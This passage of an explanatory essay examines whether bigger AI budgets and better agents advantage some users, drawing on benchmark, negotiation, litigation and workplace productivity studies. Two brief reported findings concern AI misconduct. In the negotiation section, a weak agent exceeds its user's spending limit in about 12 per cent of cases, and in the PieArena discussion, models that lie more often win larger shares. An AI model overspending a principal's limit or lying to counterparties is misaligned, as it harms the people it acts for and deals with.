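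Experiments that deliberately vary the budget provide better evidence. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five coding tasks at three levels of thinking effort. Average spending rose from about 12 cents a run at the lowest level to 56 cents at the highest. Four of the five tasks had success rates of at least 98 per cent across the experiment, so extra spending could barely improve them. Those tasks resemble the top row of the table above.

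Longer reasoning can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) made two reasoning models continue after they would have stopped by inserting the word "Wait". Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones, and it fell beyond 12,000 tokens. This is an artificial way to use more compute, and a user can avoid the loss by letting the model stop on its own.

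A stuck agent may lack information that more thinking can't supply. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) reports that on small programming tasks, tokens that supplied missing information achieved from four to more than twenty times as much as the same number spent on further computation. Users' instructions also matter. Smékal found that cutting a detailed task description down to a bare statement of the problem raised spending by about 30 per cent without any clear effect on success. In *BeyondSWE*, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 48 to 57 when it was prompted to make web searches part of its work. A user with a modest budget and clear instructions could therefore do better than a careless user with a larger budget.

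### Where larger budgets do pay

McFadyen and colleagues set budgets deliberately and tested the same six models on five benchmarks, so their study is the best guide to why the results differ. For each benchmark, they measured how much scores rose when the budget increased from the top of the range that other evaluators typically use to a much higher cap. The size of that increase varied greatly between benchmarks, so the last column below shows the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens.

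| Benchmark | Budget per task, in tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
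| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is weak evidence that more tokens hardly help, because its budget rose by little more than a third and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. HealthBench shows a much clearer plateau, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The converted figures are only approximate, especially for TerminalBench, where the range is narrow. The FrontierMath result is also limited, because the researchers used only twelve problems and the average gain amounts to between one and two problems per model.

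The software result is consistent with the earlier coding studies, but it doesn't show that extra attempts at coding are useless. On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing models to resubmit raised their success rate by 14 points, and nearly all of that gain came within three or four submissions. Most of the runs that still hadn't succeeded by then ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so a larger budget was unlikely to help them.

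*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents tasked with improving other AI models through further training. On a test of school mathematics, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used additional tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

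Feedback can keep a search productive for longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when researchers told models whether each answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the answers in advance, so only users with a reliable way to check their work, as programmers and mathematicians often have, can expect that kind of help.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on how strong the model is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A user who can afford both a better model and more tokens therefore gains more than the separate effects would suggest. Splitting the budget into ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones, because the newer models made better use of one long attempt.

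Some tasks require a minimum amount of compute. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 attempts to construct a simulation because it used up its tokens before writing anything. Someone whose plan has the same limit would pay for the preparation and get no result.

### What ARC-AGI costs show

In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 a task and 88 per cent at $20,000, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's successor. Spending a hundred times as much raised the score by 12 points and cut the failure rate from 24 to 12 per cent. Halving failures might be worth a great deal if each one were expensive.

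More recent curves flatten at much lower prices. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, from June 2026, lists the model's scores at different effort settings. On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort raised the cost from $1.68 to $2.39 a task and the score from 62 to 72 per cent. The next effort setting cost another 35 cents a task and added less than half a percentage point. On ARC-AGI-1, where the model already scored 92 per cent, spending more than twice as much added half a point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical.

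For agents, though, higher effort can cost less. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, running the whole benchmark with the standard harness cost about $49,800 with no reasoning effort and $26,100 with the maximum, and the model scored 35 per cent and 63 per cent respectively. Thinking more before each move presumably meant fewer wasted moves. With OpenAI's own harness, maximum effort scored 98.6 per cent for $17,300, the cheapest of all the runs. A user who chose the standard harness and the lowest effort to save money would have paid nearly three times as much for a far worse result, so knowing how to set up an agent can matter more than having money to spend on it.

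### Mathematics: the value of an expensive search

Open problems in mathematics are close to ideal for a large budget because they are hard, a single success is valuable, and Lean can check proofs without an expert reading every candidate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten long-standing problems and put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's API prices. OpenAI's wording suggests that this was the total for all ten, but Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, took it as the cost of each.

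Many professionals could afford either sum, but they could not use the model, an internal version of Astra that OpenAI had yet to release. The $2,000 figure also leaves out failures. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed or what they cost. If the ten successes came from a thousand attempts, $2,000 is a small part of what each discovery cost.

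A fixed list of problems avoids that difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of them (3 per cent). Ramp's heaviest spenders paid $10,200 per employee in October, which is enough to attempt 34 problems and, at that rate, solve about one. A user with $300 could attempt one problem and would probably not solve it.

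Spending more helped, but with steeply diminishing returns. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two of the problems. Across all attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, so about eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. This would be expected if each attempt had a fair chance of solving some problems and almost no chance of solving most. Bloom had also chosen the problems for their difficulty from those still open in August, after other AI systems had solved easier ones.

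The largest result of the year doesn't show how much compute matters. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean community verified the proof (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) plausibly argues that computing power was central to the proof, but Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much he used, and his own expertise may have been just as hard to replace.

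### What a twentyfold budget might buy

The roughly twentyfold gap in spending among Claude Enterprise users equals about 1.3 tenfold increases. If the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured applied, and if a heavy user and a light one each spent their whole budget on the same question, the larger budget would add about 15 points on FrontierMath, 8 on Humanity's Last Exam and almost none on HealthBench. Nobody has measured such a gap between real users, and most of their work is probably easier than FrontierMath.

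Heavy users can use their extra tokens on different questions. The analyst with forty agents gave each of them a different company. His output can grow in proportion to his budget until he runs out of time to check the reports, even if a second attempt at any one report would add nothing. If each report takes two hours to check, he can check twenty in a forty-hour week. Benchmarks that measure success per task don't measure this benefit or its limit.

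Pass/fail tests can hide a difference in quality once both users pass. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) avoids this ceiling by using Elo ratings, which rank competitors by who beats whom, as in chess. Four agent systems kept producing better solutions as their token use rose from 100,000 to 100 million. Each tenfold increase eventually brought smaller gains, and past a certain point, starting new attempts was more efficient than extending the old one.

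Fresh attempts gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens, or 10 wins in every 11 comparisons. If one user generates a hundred independent solutions and another generates ten, each of the 110 is equally likely to be the best, so the best one belongs to the first user 100 times in 110. These odds are the same however small the difference in quality is. Two programmers whose code only has to work may not care which version is slightly better, but a client choosing between two bids might.

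## Do better-equipped users win at the expense of others?

When two analysts bid for the same contract, only one gets it. If both spend twice as much on agents, both bids may improve and the client may get a better report, but one analyst still loses. Each analyst's chances depend on how much compute she has relative to her rival. An analyst whose compute grows more slowly than her rival's can therefore produce better work every year and still win less often. Each contract her rival wins also brings in a fee that could pay for more compute.

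Economists model such cases with a contest function, which converts the competitors' efforts into their chances of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it with a production function, which describes how inputs become goods. A contest function yields a probability instead of goods, and each side's effort lowers the other's chance. In the most common version, if A spends a and B spends b, A wins with probability

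aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)

The exponent r describes how strongly spending affects who wins. When r is close to 0, the outcome is nearly random, and when r is very large, the bigger spender almost always wins.

| A's spending, relative to B's | A's chance if r = 0.3 | A's chance if r = 1 | A's chance if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 55% | 67% | 80% |
| Ten times | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| Twenty times | 71% | 95% | 99.8% |

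The last row roughly matches the gap between the heaviest Claude Code users and other Claude Enterprise users. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding", although the richer side is the favourite in both.

Only the ratio of the two budgets affects the result. If both sides use ten times as much compute, their chances stay the same. If the two analysts start with equal budgets and hers triples while his grows tenfold, her chance of beating him falls from 50 per cent to 23 per cent if r is 1, or to 41 per cent if r is 0.3.

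The value of r depends on the contest. It is 1 when a client picks the best of many independent solutions, so a user with 100 solutions beats a user with 10 about 91% of the time. It is lower when extra attempts mostly repeat earlier ones, or when the client chooses partly on price or personal acquaintance. At r = 0.3, ten times the spending helps only about as much as twice the spending does at r = 1. The experiments on AI bargaining can't be used to estimate r, because they compare better and worse models rather than larger and smaller budgets.

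### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had unequal AI agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend, volunteered to let Claude trade for them. Claude interviewed each one about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and people stepped in only to hand over the goods.

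Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

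People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in only about five. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so selection can't explain the difference. Opus agents also earned $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, against a median price of $12. At those rates, somebody who made five trades would be about $13 better off with Opus. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

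The price estimates are less certain than the count of deals because the agents chose which trades to complete. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates would overstate its bargaining skill. Opus also made an item about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

Users of the weaker model apparently didn't notice that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", with 4 in the middle, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. These averages are weaker evidence if those parties were the buyer and the seller, because ratings of an Opus user's cheap purchases and expensive sales would then fall on opposite sides of 4 and cancel out.

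Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, which allows a more direct test. When they ranked the bundles of goods they ended up with, 17 preferred the one Opus got them and 11 preferred the one Haiku got them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. People may well have had a mild preference for Opus that couldn't be detected in a survey this small.

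The participants were also volunteers from a single AI company, trading spare belongings with colleagues for a few dollars. One asked his agent to be nice and not haggle. People might check a deal for a house much more carefully, and a professional seller would probably press a weak agent harder than a colleague's agent did.

Instructions to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

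An extra dollar for an Opus seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The extra deals are harder to interpret, because they could be new trades or trades that other agents would otherwise have made. The real market, which had no Haiku agents, completed 186 transactions, while the three markets that didn't count averaged 199. Four markets are too few to settle the question, but these figures give no sign that better agents increased trade overall.

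### Taking value and creating it

Simulated negotiations cover many more models and larger sums. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To compare strong and weak agents, the researchers used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. When DeepSeek-R1 was selling, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When DeepSeek-R1 was buying, weaker sellers got 7 to 14 per cent less than a second copy did.

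The paper describes that second figure as lost earnings, but it is a percentage of the sale price, so the seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a dealer buys a car for $16,000 and sells it for $17,200 instead of $20,000, the price is 14 per cent lower, but the profit drops from $4,000 to $1,200. However, the average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties largely determine the percentages, and all the models are now old.

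Weak agents also made obvious mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its user's spending limit in about 12 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 2 per cent. But agents bargained less hard when their users had more money to spend, and the price reductions they won were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budgets than at the smallest. A rich user with an excellent agent could therefore lose part of her advantage by telling it how much she can afford.

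Haggling over price alone can only move money from one side to the other. Many negotiations also cover quantities, dates or conditions, and a good agreement on those can leave both sides better off. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a case in which a buyer and a seller negotiate both a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. Choosing the right quantity increases their joint profit.

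Negotiations create more value when both sides have better agents. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the weakest group achieved 91 per cent of the largest possible joint profit and the flagship models achieved 98.9 per cent. Weak models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, while flagship models never did.

If only one user upgrades, the other may still benefit. Suppose two weak agents produce 91 out of a possible 100 and split it evenly, so each user gets 45.5. If one user switches to a better agent and the total rises to 98.9, the other gains as long as her share stays above 46 per cent.

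Liang and Xu's one test of unequal models from the same company did not work out so well for the weaker side:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Buyer's share of joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, got a larger share in both roles. Mixed pairs achieved 96.8 per cent of the possible joint profit and matched pairs 96.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The stronger agent's gain therefore came almost entirely at the expense of the weaker agent's user. However, GPT-5-mini, the weaker model, was already a competent negotiator, so a better partner had little room to increase the total.

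Paying for a flagship model did not guarantee a good share of the joint profit. As sellers against other flagships, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 per cent. The patience each agent was instructed to show mattered more than the model's company or capability, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the main experiment's design could explain. Telling an agent to be patient costs nothing, so in bargaining, as in coding, a good prompt can make up for a small budget.

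More reasoning effort made GPT-5.2 reach agreement sooner but did not change how the two sides split the profit. Both sides seem to have had the same effort setting, and the contest formula predicts an unchanged split in that case. A test of compute inequality would have to give one side more effort than the other.

Prompts can also redistribute value without adding any. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analysed a large competition between negotiating agents, found that agents prompted to be dominant won better terms but were no more likely to reach agreement and did not increase the total value. Project Deal, by contrast, detected no effect from aggressive instructions, perhaps because office colleagues gave milder instructions than people trying to win a competition.

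People who negotiate without an agent may be at a disadvantage too. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students at the end of a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5. GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the gains when they negotiated the price of a property. It took 46 per cent in a job negotiation with several issues, which was not significantly different from half.

The same study measured how much value pairs of negotiators created in a similar job negotiation. Pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the maximum, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96 per cent and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75 per cent. Adding software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round raised Gemini's result to 86 per cent, but GPT-5's by only one point. Such software uses more tokens, so extra compute could help the user of a weak model catch up in this case. However, models that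 lied more often than their opponents tended to win slightly larger shares.

The effect of unequal agents also depends on what they replace. A customer dealing with a large company is usually outmatched already. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users, and leaves open whether unequal agents would be more troubling than existing inequalities. A mediocre agent might negotiate less well than the company's agent and still get its user a better deal than she could have got alone.

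### Lawsuits

Jia and colleagues list litigation among the standard applications of contest functions, but spending is not supposed to decide who wins in court. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) made each side's success depend on the defendant's true fault as well as on both sides' efforts. The contest formula can include the merits of a case by giving each side's effort a weight. Suppose B's case deserves ten times the weight of A's, but A spends ten times as much. A wins half the time if r is 1 but only 17 per cent of the time if r is 0.3, so money distorts the outcome much less when r is low.

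The clearest measured change so far is in who goes to court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.3 per cent of cases before generative AI became widely available and 16.9 per cent afterwards, and the rise persists after adjustment for earlier trends. A second study, *Pro Se Automation*, found a similar increase. It counted 41,490 such filings in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly twice the earlier average, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. The growth was mostly in cases that rely on formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. We would expect this pattern if AI were drafting the papers, although other changes over the same years may have contributed.

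Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that AI has led more people to file without a lawyer, but that some research finds it has had little effect on outcomes.

AI may be helping plaintiffs even if their success rate is flat, because the mix of cases has changed. Suppose that 4 of 100 plaintiffs used to win, and that AI helps one more of them win. It also leads another 50 people with weaker cases to sue, and one of them wins. Six of the 150 plaintiffs have now won, which is still 4 per cent. A fair test would compare similar cases with and without AI, preferably by giving some plaintiffs access at random.

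Plaintiffs who lose can still cause expense and delay for others. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes them as an expensive new opponent for large law firms and reports that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49 per cent in 2025. *Pro Se Automation* adds that federal courts can't simply refuse cases and that no large increase in the number of judges is coming. If judges can't keep up, other litigants will wait longer, including those who don't use AI.

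These figures show what happened when cheap AI became available to almost everyone, not whether a litigant with a large AI budget beats one with a small budget. Frazier's prediction that unequal access will "soon tip the scales of justice" is conjecture, based on large law firms developing their own models while people without lawyers are unsure how they may use AI. Frazier also cites a finding that legal representation reduces the likelihood of removal from the country by 35 percentage points, but this concerns lawyers rather than AI, and it may partly reflect lawyers choosing stronger cases.

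Another of Frazier's examples suggests that AI could narrow the gap. In research by Julian Nyarko of Stanford, law professors compared answers to complex legal questions and preferred AI's to other professors' 75 per cent of the time. Frazier proposes a public token allowance to give poorer litigants that kind of help. But a lawsuit also requires gathering evidence, meeting deadlines and negotiating.

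### Job applications

Hiring is also a contest, but the argument here rests on arithmetic rather than data. Suppose a hundred equally good applicants want one job, so each has a 1 per cent chance. If one of them uses an agent to put ten times as much effort into her application, her chance rises to 9 per cent if r is 1, or to 2 per cent if r is 0.3. If everyone does the same, each applicant's chance returns to 1 per cent. If 99 applicants have agents and one can't afford one, that applicant's chance falls to 0.1 per cent if r is 1, or to 0.5 per cent if r is 0.3. Early users therefore gain an advantage that disappears as others catch up, and those left out end up worse off than before anyone had AI.

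Using agents to apply for more jobs has a similar result. If everybody sends ten times as many applications for the same vacancies, each application is a tenth as likely to succeed.

Competing can use up much of what the winner gains. In the model in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), N equal rivals who each choose their best level of effort spend a combined r × (N − 1)/N of the prize's value. With r = 1, two rivals together spend half the prize's value, and a hundred spend 99 per cent. With r = 0.3, a hundred rivals spend about 30 per cent. Cheaper AI doesn't reduce these shares, because in this model everyone responds to a lower price by buying proportionally more effort.

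The model leaves out any benefit from a better match between worker and job. An agent might find its user a suitable job that she would never have seen, which would help her and her new employer. More interviews for people with agents would not be evidence of better matching, since they could be taking those interviews from other applicants. Vacancies that fill faster or new employees who stay longer would be better evidence.

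## Who gains most when people have the same AI tools?

People who compete for the same work usually differ in ability as well as budget, and an AI tool may help a weak analyst more than a strong one, or less. Suppose that without AI, the strong analyst writes ten reports a week and the weak one writes six. A tool that mainly helps weak analysts might add one report to the strong analyst's output and four to the weak one's. If both have it, they write eleven and ten. If only the strong analyst can afford it, they write eleven and six. The weak analyst therefore loses more by not having the tool than the strong one would.

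A tool that helps skilled people more widens the gap instead. If it raised the strong analyst's output from ten reports to fourteen and the weak analyst's from six to seven, the gap would grow from four reports to seven even though both had the same tool. Free access for everyone wouldn't prevent that. Researchers have found both narrowing and widening gaps.

### Where weaker workers gained most

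The best-known example of AI narrowing the gap between workers is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company, which used data from 2020 and 2021. The company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026, that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 to 15 per cent on average and by 30 to 35 per cent among less experienced workers. The most skilled workers gained very little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly. Imas notes that the assistant was well suited to finding patterns in past conversations, which would give novices much of what their experienced colleagues already knew.

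*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) lists several other experiments in which weaker workers gained more. At Boston Consulting Group, for example, AI improved the work of initially weaker consultants by about 43 per cent and that of the top half by 17 per cent. In Merali's experiment, the slower translators also saved the most time. But all of these experiments compared people in the same occupation, whom employers or clients had already selected for broadly similar abilities.

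To compare people who differed more, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. The less educated group had finished secondary school and completed less than half of any further qualification. The more educated group had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business such as a café, and had to study a short report, diagnose the problem and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. An AI model graded the replies from 0 to 10, and two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand gave very similar scores.

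The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI and 0.139 higher when both groups had it, so the assistant closed three-quarters of the gap. Because everybody worked alone, the same averages also show what would happen if only one group had the assistant. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen person from the more educated group would write the better reply, assuming scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

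| Who has AI | Less educated group's score | More educated group's score | Gap | Chance that the more educated person does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 65% |
| Everybody | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Only the more educated | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 84% |
| Only the less educated | 1.24 | 0.55 | –0.69 | 31% |

The gap between more and less educated people is about ten times as large when only the more educated have AI as when everyone has it. On this task, at least, access mattered more than education, since less educated people with the assistant comfortably outperformed more educated people without it.

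How much the gap narrowed depends partly on the grading scale. About 21 per cent of the more educated people with AI scored at least 9.75 out of 10, compared with 13 per cent of the less educated. Those high scorers had little room to do better, so a harder task might have left a larger gap. But most scores were well below the maximum, and Cruces and colleagues reasonably conclude that the limit on scores doesn't explain the whole result.

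The gap also narrowed because many people handed in the assistant's work. Among those who used it, 64 per cent pasted its full text into their reply. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do this, while more educated users more often combined the text with their own writing. The more educated also gave the assistant more detailed instructions on how to reason through the problem, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

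Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. The more educated outscored the less educated by 0.300 standard deviations among people who had worked alone and by 0.200 among people who had used the assistant. The difference between those gaps could easily be chance (p = 0.398). Using AI hadn't harmed anyone's understanding, and it seems to have slightly improved the less educated group's, but most of that group's gain depended on still having the assistant. Less educated workers would therefore lose far more than their better educated colleagues if their employer cancelled the subscription.

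Experiments also make access more equal than it is in most workplaces. Cruces and colleagues built the assistant into the page and offered a tutorial, after which 81 per cent of the less educated participants and 86 per cent of the more educated used it. Imas points out that outside experiments, workers often decide for themselves whether to use AI, and cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which managers used it at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff and only 36 per cent of workers felt properly trained. A tool that would narrow the gap if everyone used it can widen it in practice, because the people who would gain least are the most likely to use it.

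### Where stronger users pulled ahead

Running a business is harder to delegate to a chatbot than answering an email. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly selected some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive an AI adviser based on GPT-4. According to Imas, these owners used it through WhatsApp for five months, while the others received a standard business guide.

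The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenues or profits, but its effect differed between weak and strong businesses. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. If a weak business had been earning half as much as a strong one, changes of that size would leave it earning about 39 per cent as much. The gain for strong businesses is less certain than the loss for weak ones. The firmest result is that the effect on weak businesses was more than 0.20 standard deviations lower than the effect on strong ones.

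Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can reduce revenue or raise costs without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that suited their circumstances.

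This helps explain why the results differ so much from those in Argentina. The Argentine participants could paste in a good answer without knowing why it was good. The Kenyan owners received a mixture of good and bad ideas and had to tell them apart, which took judgement that the weaker owners lacked. Highly trained people can fail in the same way. When the Boston consultants used AI on a task outside its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it, apparently because they trusted confident but wrong answers.

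The weaker Kenyan owners would have done better without the adviser. The adviser was a text-only chatbot built on a model that is now very old. An agent that can read a shop's accounts might give weaker owners advice that fits their business. But if they still choose the wrong suggestion, the agent could carry out that suggestion faster.

In other cases, the skill that matters is skill with AI itself. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent on the final exam, and the others averaged 48 per cent. The comparison is less reliable because 20 people dropped out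 of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT group.

Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low grades, and prior knowledge of the subject made no significant difference either. The students who gained most had greater "AI Interaction Competence", meaning skill at writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining them over several rounds. Beginners with this skill gained the most of all, much more than beginners without it.

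The reliability of this result depends on how Anand and Idan measured the skill, which they describe in two contradictory ways. They list it among the things students assessed for themselves in the initial survey, but in the results section they say they inferred it from students' behaviour. A self-assessment might partly measure confidence or enthusiasm. The skill also wasn't randomly assigned, so students who had more of it may have differed in other ways that helped them learn.

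Anand and Idan randomly assigned different kinds of help to the beginners who used ChatGPT. Those who also received a map of the essential topics, with a recommended order for studying them, averaged 45 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for those who received nothing extra. The standard deviation of their scores was 14 points instead of 22. The difference in averages falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the map seems to have helped students with low AI skill the most. It also seems to have helped more than requiring an extra hour of study each day, since the group with that requirement averaged 37 per cent.

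### Coding agents and expertise

The first AI coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. In field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, Cui and colleagues found that such an assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) treats agents as a second generation of tools. With agents, developers type less and spend more time deciding what to ask for and judging the results.

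Even before agents became common, however, one very large study found that experienced programmers gained more from AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They then compared each developer's output in periods when AI wrote more of their code with periods when it wrote less. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covered about 160,000 developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI wrote 37 per cent of less experienced programmers' code and 27 per cent of experienced programmers' code, but that only the experienced group became more productive. Their output rose by 6.2 per cent, according to Corvinus University of Budapest.

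Cui's experiments are better evidence of AI's effects because the researchers assigned access at random. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their study to identify causes. A developer starting a new project might both use more AI and submit more code, even if neither caused the other. Daniotti and colleagues also counted contributions without measuring their value. The different settings may also explain part of the disagreement. A junior employee at Microsoft has senior colleagues who can catch the assistant's mistakes, whereas a newcomer working alone on GitHub may spend the time saved on correcting them.

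An early study of coding agents, by Sarkar at the University of Chicago, examined the tool Cursor. According to LeadDev, it covered tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience were 6 per cent more likely to accept the agent's code. With autocomplete, less experienced developers had been more likely to accept suggestions. Acceptance rates don't measure productivity, but experienced developers might accept more of the agent's code because they give clearer instructions or recognise good code sooner.

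Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides more direct evidence on results, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate how well the user understood the task. The study's strictest measure of success required a concrete sign that the work was done, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

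| User's expertise at the task | Verified success | At least partial success | Verified success after running into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 4% |
| Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% | up to 15% (experts) |

Sessions by intermediate users succeeded about twice as often as sessions by novices, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without writing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions in the same month that involved the same kind of work and had a similar estimated value.

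Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not seniority or the ability to program. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent. That gap stayed the same over the seven months. Coding agents therefore seem to reduce the advantage of knowing how to write code, while leaving a large advantage for people who understand the problem.

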